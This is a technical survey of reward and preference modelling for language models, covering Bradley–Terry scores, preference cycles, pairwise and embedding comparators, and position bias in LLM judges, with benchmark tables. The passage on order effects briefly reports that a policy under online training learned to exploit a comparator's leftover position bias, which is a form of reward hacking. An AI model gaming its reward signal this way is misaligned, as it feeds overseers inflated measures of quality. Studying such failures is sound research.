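Bradley and Terry's original method gives each competitor its own free score, which works for tournaments. A public chatbot ranking that Sun and colleagues cite had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. Data for reward models usually contain each output only once, so N outputs come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N. The network therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, so that comparing two outputs also provides information about similar ones. In 1973 Springall predicted scores with a weighted sum of features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's learned probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that a true score exists and varies smoothly with the numerical representation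 of the text.

They also argue that many uses don't need the full model. To pick the best of several outputs, a developer only needs the scores to be in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order leads to the same choice. They therefore trained ordinary classifiers to predict from one output alone whether it had won its comparison, and used each classifier's log-odds as the score.

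The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Existing reward models acted as annotators, with 5% to 38% of labels wrong. Each trained comparator chose the best of 500 outputs, and the annotating model then scored the choice. The classifiers usually did better and lost less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, judging by how often people disagree about the same pair.

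The simulated annotators made errors with a probability given by the sigmoid of the true score gap, so the Bradley–Terry model was correct by construction. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well either method works when no set of scores fits the preferences. The argument about order also doesn't apply to uses that need a probability, or to training that averages scores over many outputs, because the sizes of the gaps between scores matter there.

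### Predicting a distribution over scores

A single score can't express doubt about the quality of an output. Two poems may both score 5, one because everybody finds it average and the other because half the raters love it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore has a language model rate each output from 1 to 9 and reads the probability that the model gives to each digit. If p(s) is the probability of rating s for y, and p'(s') the probability of rating s' for y', the preference probability is

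P(y ≻ y' | x) = Σ_s p(s) · Σ_{s' < s} p'(s')

This is the chance that y gets the higher rating if the two ratings are drawn independently. Training maximises it for the recorded winners.

Suppose A gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while B gets a 6 or a 5 with probability 0.5 each. A's rating is higher with probability 0.6, B's is higher with probability 0.2, and they tie at 5 with probability 0.2. The two preference probabilities add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so the formula breaks antisymmetry. Counting a tie as half a win for each output would restore antisymmetry and give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

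The researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on 130,000 comparisons. Their 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the older systems they list. In a cleaner test, which kept the same model but swapped the training loss for the Bradley–Terry one, performance fell by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The gain from predicting a distribution therefore looks real but modest. The method scores an output by its average rating. Using the most probable rating instead produced many ties and lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5 points.

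The method can also use labels of absolute quality. If annotators mark an output as bad, normal or good, training concentrates its probability on ratings 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. In a test on role-play, where people had checked these labels carefully, the average over four measures was:

| Training method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5% | 66.3% |
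| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| Distribution over ratings | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Distribution with quality labels | 65.4% | 70.2% |

The distribution alone barely beat a Bradley–Terry model whose loss required a margin between winner and loser. Most of the advantage over that stronger baseline came from the quality labels, which add information that pairwise choices don't contain. On the four general benchmarks, where an AI model had supplied most of the quality labels, the labels left the 32-billion-parameter model's average almost unchanged, at 73.9%.

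### When no set of scores fits

Munos and colleagues describe three types of rater, in equal shares, who each have a private score for three outputs:

| Output | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Each type ranks the outputs consistently. But types 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, types 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and types 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. The pooled preferences therefore form a cycle in which each output beats the next with probability 2/3. No scores can reproduce this, since y₁ would have to score higher than y₂, y₂ higher than y₃, and y₃ higher than y₁.

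Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each output's average win rate against the outputs in the data. With balanced data, each of the three outputs here beats one of the others 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3 of the time, so its average win rate is 1/2. The model therefore gives all three the same score and returns 1/2 for every pair. The average loss stays at 0.69 however much data is added, while the true probabilities would give 0.64. A comparator that reads both outputs together can return 2/3 for each of these pairs.

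The derivation fails because the noise differs between outputs. Raters disagree sharply about y₁ but not about y₃. A distribution over ratings can capture some of this. Suppose the ratings are spread evenly over 2, 4 and 9 for y₁, over 1, 6 and 8 for y₂, and over 3, 5 and 7 for y₃. Then y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 5/9. The probability is below 2/3 because the formula draws the two ratings independently, as if from two different people. Once the method reduces each distribution to its average, all three outputs score 5 and the cycle disappears again.

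Scores can fail even without a cycle. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of outputs. In the example above, they add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08. Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.75. There is no cycle, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 1.10. Scores fitted to balanced data would give probabilities of 0.68 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.82 for A over C. These scores rank the outputs correctly, but each probability is off by about seven percentage points.

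The fitted ranking can also contradict majority preferences that contain no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue only six, because everybody prefers red to green. With balanced data, Bradley–Terry orders outputs by their total wins, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. So it gives red the highest score and a probability of about 0.58 of beating blue, when the true figure is 0.40. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal, because red has the highest win rate against a random rival, but a majority prefers blue to either other colour.

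A reward model can be so simple that it ranks two outputs in the opposite order from every rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In their example, the two outputs have almost identical features, and the other comparisons determine the weights. A large network that can adjust its features is less prone to this error.

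### How often preferences form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of candidates grows. The theorem assumes at least three labelers, each of whom independently picks one of the n! possible rankings of n outputs, with equal probability. An output beats another if a majority of these labelers rank it higher. Then, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂,

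P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

The researchers' conclusion that reward models can't fully capture human preferences depends on assumptions about raters, and there are good reasons to doubt that real raters fit them.

If every ranking is equally probable, no output is better than any other. This might nearly hold for eight competent haikus, but not for eight answers to a factual question when some are wrong. In a later version, Liu and colleagues call the assumption strong and often unrealistic, and they extend the theorem to a case where each output has a positive weight. A labeler then builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next output with a probability proportional to its weight.

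A more serious problem is that the cycles arise in the votes of a particular group of labelers, not in the population they come from. If all rankings are equally likely, a new rater prefers any output to any other with probability 1/2, which equal scores represent perfectly. If labelers build their rankings from weights as described, a new rater puts an output with weight w above one with weight w' with probability w / (w + w'), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Three labelers may well produce a cycle by chance, but three others would produce a different one. A comparator meant to predict a random person's choice should ignore such cycles. The theorem is a problem for developers who want to reproduce the majority verdicts of one fixed panel.

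The theorem also doesn't specify its constants, so it isn't clear whether a typical training group of eight candidates is large enough for the result to matter.

A simulation by Liu and colleagues is more relevant to populations. They drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three outputs, with all mixtures equally likely, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. Real mixtures are probably more lopsided, which could make cycles rarer, but groups with firmly opposed tastes could make them more common.

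Data on real raters would settle the matter, but the available evidence mostly concerns language models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in rankings of language models on a benchmark with 57 subjects and found at least one cycle in 51 of them. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the search covered every combination of three measures. The result shows how easily cycles appear when criteria conflict, which is relevant to a judge that combines several criteria, but it doesn't measure how often people's pooled choices form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that when a language model supplies the labels, its choices can look cyclic because they mix several orderings, each of them coherent.

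### How the scores depend on which outputs were compared

When Bradley–Terry is the wrong model, its scores depend on which pairs the data happen to contain. If nobody compares y₃ with y₁ in the three-rater cycle, the scores fit the remaining data perfectly, with a gap of ln 2 between y₁ and y₂ and another between y₂ and y₃. These scores imply that y₁ beats y₃ with odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80, but the true probability is 0.33. Leaving out a different pair would give a different output the highest score.

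Less extreme imbalances matter too. Suppose both outputs in each comparison come from a policy that produces y₁ half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The many comparisons with y₁ raise the score of y₃, which usually beats y₁, and lower the score of y₂, which usually loses to y₁. The fitted model gives y₃ a probability of 0.58 of beating y₂, when the true probability is again 0.33. Munos and colleagues prove in general that if Bradley–Terry scores can't represent the preferences exactly, the best scores change with the policy that generated the outputs. Since training changes the policy, a reward model fitted at the start may not be the best fit later, even if people's preferences stay the same.

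*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that, with enough data, the fitted probabilities are as close to the true ones as any scores can make them. Closeness means the KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each appears in the data. Training therefore fits frequent pairs well at the expense of rare ones.

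The researchers tested this on artificial preferences that followed Bradley–Terry exactly, and on a version altered so that no scores could fit them exactly but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered ones. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so the remaining difference came from the model's form rather than a shortage of data.

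They also identify a way of collecting data that makes Bradley–Terry exactly right, which is to draw each prompt's winning output from one distribution and its losing output, independently, from another. Pairing outputs from a good generator with outputs from a bad one meets this condition automatically, but making each winner by editing the corresponding loser probably doesn't.

The choice of comparisons matters even if true scores exist. The same researchers trained four scoring layers, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public data set, and tested them all on the same pairs from one of those sets, UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions and answers. The layer trained on UltraFeedback was 82.2% accurate, and the one trained on Anthropic's comparisons was 74.0% accurate. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure how well scores carry over between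 data sets, not how well they match people's judgments.

### Why developers still use one score

A reward model can rank eight outputs by scoring each one once, whereas Swap-Pair needs 56 messages. The reward model's ranking also can't contain a cycle, and it doesn't depend on the order of presentation or on which other candidates are present. The drawback is that the model makes errors on preferences that one score per output can't represent. The size of these errors depends on the strength of the cycles. For example, if each output in a cycle beats the next 51% of the time, a model that returns 1/2 is off by one percentage point.

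The benchmark results don't show a clear loss of accuracy either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists two reward models from DeepSeek with 27 billion parameters each, one that scores outputs separately with Bradley–Terry and one that reads both together. The first averaged 68.6% on the four benchmarks and the second 69.0%. Without RewardBench, whose test data is known to have leaked into training sets, the first did better, with 64.3% against 62.9%. These benchmarks mostly measure how often a model picks the correct winner, so they wouldn't reveal errors in its probabilities.

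A weaker defence is that training with a reward model does follow the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison, a result by Xiao and colleagues that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites. With one vote per pair, an output that beats every other also has the most wins, so the conflict between red and blue can't arise. But the "majority" for each pair is then one person's choice, and a different evaluator might have chosen the other output.

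A developer can check whether one score per output is enough by collecting many human labels for each pair in a few triples of outputs. If it is, the log-odds around each triple should add up to zero. With 100 labels per pair, a cycle as strong as the one in the three-rater example would give a total of 2.08 with a standard error of about 0.37, which is easy to detect. With five labels per pair, the standard error would be about 1.6, and the cycle could be mistaken for noise. Most preference data have fewer than five labels per pair, so the developer would need to collect a small set of labels specifically for this check. The check also tests only the form of the model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a consistent taste for concise answers or familiar formats fits Bradley–Terry scores perfectly, even where it leads raters to choose the worse output.

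## Reading both outputs together

A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both outputs in one pass and returns the probability that one output is better than the other. Unlike a model that scores each output separately, it can compare the two as it reads. Its probabilities also don't have to come from a difference between scores, so it can represent cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A design can have either property without the other, so each needs separate evidence.

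### From a template to a probability

Munos and colleagues built their model for summaries out of an ordinary language model:

1. A program fills in a template with the original text, the two summaries and a request to answer 1 or 2. The template ends where the answer would go.
2. The language model reads the template and computes a number, called a logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next.
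3. The program keeps the logit of one chosen token and ignores the rest.
4. The sigmoid function turns that logit into P(y ≻ y' | x).
5. The training program fits the network to 92,820 recorded human choices with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The choice of token in step 3 is arbitrary. Its logit initially measures how well the token would continue the text, and training turns it into the log-odds of a preference. The template presumably still helps, because a language model can do some of the comparing before this training.

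PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin released in 2023, is the same kind of comparator built differently. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that PairRM joins the prompt and the two outputs into one sequence, with special markers between them, and that a small classification layer at the last position predicts the winner. It has no written instruction and doesn't use the language model's vocabulary.

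Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, kept the vocabulary. They labeled the two outputs A and B and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to write the letter of the better one. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters, then

P(y ≻ y' | x) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.20 and everything else 0.20, the result is 0.75. This design's log-odds, ln(p_A / p_B), equal the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", whereas Munos and colleagues use a single logit.

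In all three designs the network reads one output before the other, so the probabilities it gives for the two orders may not add up to 1.

### How much accuracy it adds

Munos and colleagues also trained a reward model of the same size, 3 billion parameters, on the same comparisons. The pairwise model reached a test accuracy of about 0.78 and the reward model about 0.76. This is weak evidence that the pairwise model is better. Both figures are the highest points on learning curves measured on the test set, so they overstate the accuracy of both models. The test set contained only choices that people had made with high confidence, and accuracy doesn't take into account the size of the probabilities. Even if the gap is real, we can't tell whether it came from reading the summaries side by side or from dropping the scores. Munos and colleagues say that their experiments illustrate a method and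 don't prove it superior.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, ran a broader test. They trained both kinds of comparator from the same language models on the same data and measured accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench:

| Language model | Comparator | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
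| Gemma-2B | Bradley–Terry | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Pairwise | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Pairwise | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The only large differences are in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. One plausible explanation is that two solutions often differ in a single step, which a network that reads both can find and check. The comparison may understate how well the pairwise model can perform, because the team spent more than 2,000 GPU-hours tuning the data and settings mainly for Bradley–Terry. Dong and colleagues report almost the same gap for Llama-3-8B, 94.7% against 86.4%, but the two teams overlap, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

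Later results make the gap look less fundamental. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained a Bradley–Terry model on about 80,000 comparisons from a newer data set, starting from the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 94.9% on the same reasoning questions without reading two solutions together. Better data, perhaps helped by the newer language model, apparently raised the score as much as side-by-side reading had. The near tie between DeepSeek's two models in the previous section supports the same conclusion. Reading both outputs may still help when good training data on reasoning is scarce, but there is no sign of a large general advantage.

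### Does it matter where the outputs came from?

Munos and colleagues also argue that a pairwise model should depend less on which policy generated the outputs in its training data. If the model can fit each pair's probability separately, it reaches the lowest average loss by returning the true probability for every pair. Making a pair more common gives errors on it more weight in that average, but doesn't change the probability that minimizes the loss.

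A Bradley–Terry model has to trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, which is why oversampling y₁ distorted its probabilities in the three-rater cycle. An unrestricted pairwise model would learn the true probabilities from the same data. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers could keep a pairwise model from one round of training to the next and add new comparisons, but would have to refit a reward model completely.

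The argument assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any set of probabilities. It applies only to pairs that have some chance of appearing in the data. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data, the model will be more accurate where the data contain more comparisons.

Assuming that each output has its own score can make the estimated probabilities more accurate. Suppose people compare eight equally good outputs, with ten votes on each of the 28 pairs. If we estimate each pair's probability from its own ten votes, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Bradley–Terry also uses the votes on the other pairs, which depend on the same scores, and its standard error is about 8 points. With K outputs, the first error is √(K/2) times the second, or 5 times for 50 outputs. A pairwise network should do better than separate estimates because it can learn from similar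 pairs, but it loses some of the accuracy that assuming scores provides.

Training also moves the policy towards outputs that the data hardly cover. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two chat models from the same family, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, so typical answers from one model are vastly less probable under the other. In practice, a comparator trained on one model's answers must extrapolate to the other's, although the data could in principle contain any pair.

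In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) developed a method for finding the resulting errors. They trained several preference models on the same comparisons, expecting the models to agree on familiar pairs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. One language model then wrote an answer intended to keep this disagreement low, and a second read that answer and wrote a rival one intended to make the disagreement high.

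The goal was to find pairs of outputs on which the preference models' average prediction favoured the wrong output even though the true preference was clear. In tests where an artificial preference function supplied the true preferences, the trained language models produced more such pairs than the untrained ones. A developer could send these pairs to human raters instead of randomly chosen ones. The method misses errors that all the preference models share.

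### The cost of comparing every pair

A pairwise model needs K(K − 1)/2 passes to compare every pair among K outputs, or K(K − 1) if it runs each pair in both orders. A reward model needs K passes.

| Outputs per prompt | Scores | Pairs, one order | Pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Dong and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in every round of training. Scoring each answer separately takes 320,000 passes, while comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt once would take 2.4 million. Each pass of the pairwise model is also longer, because its input contains two outputs.

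They ranked the answers with their Bradley–Terry model, although their pairwise model was better at reasoning, partly because the Bradley–Terry model needed less computation. Their policy's answers were also getting longer, and it is easier to subtract a length penalty from a score than to build one into a comparison.

The extra computation matters much less if training samples only two outputs per prompt, since one pass over both then replaces a separate pass over each. A developer who only wants the best of K outputs can run a knockout tournament with K − 1 comparisons, but if the preferences form a cycle, the winner may depend on how the outputs are paired.

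### Giving each output a vector

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference embedding Model (GPM) to represent cycles without a separate pass for every pair. The network reads each output alone, with the prompt, and returns a short list of numbers, or vector, where a reward model would return one score. A fixed formula then combines two vectors into log-odds. If y has the vector (a, b) and y' has (a', b'), then

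log-odds of y over y' = a·b' − b·a'

Swapping the outputs flips the sign of the score. This property, called skew-symmetry, makes the comparator antisymmetric without training, as Bradley–Terry is. The idea comes from utility theory, where products of this kind are the classical way to allow for cyclic preferences, according to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

If both vectors have length 1, we can picture them as points on a circle. The formula then gives the sine of the angle from y to y', measured anticlockwise. Each output beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything less than half a turn behind. Three outputs spaced 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle:

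| Output | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0° | (1, 0) |
| y₂ | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| y₃ | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The log-odds of y₁ over y₂ are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.70 for y₂ over y₃ and for y₃ over y₁. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.8 would lower all three probabilities to 2/3 and reproduce the three-rater cycle.

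The multiplier matters because a sine never exceeds 1, and log-odds of 1 give a probability of only 0.73. In training, Zhang and colleagues divided the result by 0.1, which allows log-odds of up to 10. With that setting, vectors 120 degrees apart would give a probability of 0.9998, so the network must learn smaller angles or a smaller multiplier to produce a mild preference. Anyone who wants probabilities from such a model has to apply the same division.

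Longer vectors contain several such pairs of numbers. The model applies the formula to each pair and takes a weighted sum of the results. A separate part of the network computes the weights from the prompt. One pair might capture correctness and another style, though nothing in training assigns them these roles.

GPM needs K network passes for K outputs. The program must still combine every pair of vectors, but each pair takes only a few multiplications. GPM can represent preference cycles, but it cannot check one solution against another because the network processes each output separately.

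### What the vectors can represent

Bradley–Terry is a special case. If two outputs have scores r and r' and vectors (r, 1) and (r', 1), the formula gives r·1 − 1·r' = r − r'. The published models require vectors of length 1, which these are not, but unit vectors separated by small angles can give nearly the same log-odds. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 1.10, then A beats C with log-odds of 2.20 under Bradley–Terry and 2.19 with unit vectors and a multiplier of 10.

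Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors can also reproduce any other set of preferences. If each of K outputs has a vector of 2K numbers, the vectors can exactly match any table of log-odds in which swapping two outputs flips the sign. In the proof, half of each vector identifies the output, and the other half stores its log-odds against every output, halved and with the sign reversed. The formula then combines the two relevant entries to give the right value.

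In effect, the vectors store the whole table. A second theorem cuts the length to K when K is even, but the required length still grows with the number of outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested models with vectors of two to eight numbers, and any fixed length is too short for some tables. The theorem also doesn't show whether a network can learn the right vectors from text.

Huang and colleagues identified a simple case that two numbers can't represent, in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. The fourth can only beat answers within half a turn ahead of it, but the three answers in the cycle must span more than half the circle. Four numbers are enough, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other can put the fourth answer ahead.

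They also argue that for any fixed vector length, there is some cycle of preferences that the vectors cannot represent together with an answer that beats every member of the cycle. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes one particular arrangement of vectors for the cycle. Their own four-number construction can represent the same preferences along with an answer that beats every member.

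Their remedy is to give each output a score as well as a vector:

log-odds = (r − r') + the GPM term

The scores can then represent an overall ranking, while the vectors account for departures from it. On artificial data with one dominant answer and a cycle, this hybrid learned faster than a GPM with four numbers and ended up more accurate.

### What the vectors gain on benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues first published their results in 2024, and Huang and colleagues retrained the same kinds of model in 2026. Both teams used a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. The table gives average accuracy, using the best vector length for each model:

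| Test | Language model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
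| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

GPM's original gain of 7.4 percentage points over Bradley–Terry on Gemma-2B shrank to 1.2 in the later test, mostly because the Bradley–Terry model did better. It may have done better because Huang and colleagues divided its score differences by 0.1 too, while the Bradley–Terry loss that Zhang and colleagues give has no such division. On RewardBench 2, a newer test in which the comparator picks the best of four answers, GPM and Bradley–Terry are practically tied.

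The hybrid narrowly leads every comparison that includes it. When parts of its design were removed or changed, the Llama-3.1-8B average on RewardBench 2 ranged from 70.0% to 71.3%, and some simplified versions beat the full one. A lead of 0.9 points is smaller than that 1.3-point spread. Choosing the best vector length on the test itself also favours GPM and the hybrid, because Bradley–Terry has no length to choose.

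GPM has a clear advantage on data with deliberate cycles. Zhang and colleagues took answers already rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and chose the winner of each pair by a different quality so that the winners formed a cycle. GPM predicted 100% of the winners in all four data sets, while Bradley–Terry predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The better Bradley–Terry results were close to the limit of 66.7%, since no set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right. The test confirms that a network can learn such vectors. It doesn't show that GPM would predict cycles among new answers, because the test pairs came from the data set used for training. It also offers no evidence that people's preferences often form cycles.

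A comparator that represents preferences better doesn't automatically produce a better policy either. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for three rounds using each comparator's probabilities. With comparators based on Gemma-2B, the GPM-trained policy won 45.6% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 42.1% for the policy trained with Bradley–Terry. But its answers were 17% longer, and after the benchmark's correction for length it won 36.1%, against 40.0%. When Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, the corrected win rates were almost equal, at 40.3% and 40.1%.

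## Removing the effect of which output is shown first

A network that reads both outputs in one sequence need not be antisymmetric, because "A then B" and "B then A" are different inputs.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the usual loss may teach a comparator to favour the first output. If the training program always puts the recorded winner first, the comparator can reach a loss of zero by always returning 1, regardless of the outputs.

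### Measuring the effect

To measure the order effect, an evaluator can run every pair in both orders and report two numbers. The first is the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the comparator picks a different output after the swap. The second is the share of comparisons won by the output shown first, which should be 50% if neither position has an advantage. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) uses this second measure.

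Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of outputs in both orders. It picks the same output both times in 70 pairs, whichever comes first in 24, and whichever comes second in 6. The flip rate, the share of pairs where the choice changes with the order, is 30%, and the first position wins 118 of 200 runs, or 59%. If the 30 flips had split evenly, the first position would have won exactly half the runs, even though the order would still have changed the choice in 30% of pairs.

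Some flips come from random sampling rather than from swapping the outputs. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts without any swap when its answers were sampled at random. A flip rate therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs in the same order.

The same researchers estimated the order effect of 15 judges in log-odds. The judges compared answers that the researchers had assembled from true and false statements. A positive number favours the first answer:

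| Judge | Order effect | Chance that the first of two equally rated answers wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.31 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% |

Some of these estimates rest on little data, since Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged a single set of 30 answers. Still, stronger models don't seem to have reliably smaller order effects. Opus 4.8 had a large one but identified the five best answers in its set. An order effect only flips pairs whose score gap is smaller than the effect, and the researchers had run every pair in both orders.

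Image judges can do much worse. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports how often three of them agreed with people before and after a swap:

| Judge | Original order | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% |

A judge that picks the same image in both orders is equally accurate in both, so each of these judges must have changed its choice on at least 30% of the pairs. The original order apparently put the better image in the favoured position most of the time, which made the judges look far more accurate than they were. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), having the judges write their own criteria only narrowed the accuracy gaps between the two orders to 28 to 32 points. Adding examples of human preferences narrowed them to about 9 or 10 points.

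### Corrections that need one call per comparison

The simplest precaution is to randomise the order in the training data. If f(y, y') is the comparator's probability that the first output wins, the loss that Tang and colleagues use is

loss = −½ ln f(winner, loser) − ½ ln( 1 − f(loser, winner) )

A comparator that always returns 1 now has an infinite loss. Randomising the order adds no calls when the comparator is in use, but it doesn't remove the order effect completely. Tang and colleagues found that online training could easily exploit the remaining effect. Presumably the effect varied with the text, so the policy could learn to write outputs that did unusually well in the first position. A constant advantage shouldn't be exploitable, because every output in that position would get it. The researchers ended up running the comparator in both orders and declaring y the winner if f(y, y')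 was greater than f(y', y).

A developer who can't retrain a judge can adjust its probabilities. If p is the judge's probability for the first output, Liusie and colleagues replace it with

p̂ = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

and choose α so that both positions win equally often. This multiplies the odds by α, which is the same as adding ln α to the log-odds. Reweighting is therefore the same correction as adding one bias term, and the only question is how to estimate the constant.

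*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the order effect from the judge's average probability that the first output is better. If that average is 0.70, its log-odds are 0.85, and the method subtracts 0.85 from the log-odds of every comparison. A probability of 0.90 then becomes 0.79.

This estimate tends to be too small. Suppose the order effect is 2 and every pair has a score gap of 1. The first output gets a probability of 0.953 (log-odds of 3) when it is the better one and 0.731 (log-odds of 1) when it is the worse one. If the order is random, these probabilities average 0.842, which has log-odds of 1.67. Balancing the wins uses the median log-odds instead, which here is midway between 3 and 1, at the correct value of 2.

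Both methods work without human labels but require the outputs to be shown in random order. If better outputs usually come first, the correction removes real differences in quality.

### Averaging the two orders

Running both orders and averaging the results makes any comparator antisymmetric, at the cost of two calls per comparison. The result depends on whether we average probabilities or log-odds. Take a true log-odds gap of 1 in favour of y and an order effect of 2:

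| | Log-odds for y | Probability for y |
|---|---|---|
| y shown first | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.953 |
| y shown second | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.269 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.45 | 0.611 |
| Mean of the log-odds | 1 | 0.731 |

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the order effect is constant, both averages pick the same winner in every pair, but averaging probabilities pulls every preference towards 1/2. A policy trained on the probability minus 1/2 would get a signal of 0.111 here instead of 0.231, a reduction of 52%. The reduction is largest for close pairs. With a gap of 4, the two averages are 0.939 and 0.982, so the signal shrinks by only 9%.

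Averaging probabilities can also make consistent preferences look inconsistent. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, again with an order effect of 2. The averaged probabilities have log-odds of 0.45 for each of these pairs but 1.05 for A over C, whereas Bradley–Terry scores require the sum, 0.90. A developer who is checking whether one score per output is enough should therefore average log-odds.

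However, 0.611 correctly gives how often this judge would pick y if the order were random. Averaging log-odds also depends on extreme probabilities being trustworthy. If a judge returns 0.9999 in one order and 0.10 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 0.97, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.55. If the judge returns only a winner, there are no finite log-odds to average.

### Building antisymmetry in

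Reward models and the skew-symmetric embedding model avoid order effects by reading each output separately. A network that reads both together can also be antisymmetric by design. If z(y, y') is the number it computes when y comes first, define the log-odds as

½ · [ z(y, y') − z(y', y) ]

Swapping the outputs flips the sign of the score. This method is the same as averaging the log-odds over both orders, except that training also uses the average, so training and use each take two passes.

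| Remedy | Calls per comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order in training | 1 | Leaves some order effect |
| Reweighting or a bias term | 1 | Assumes one effect for all pairs |
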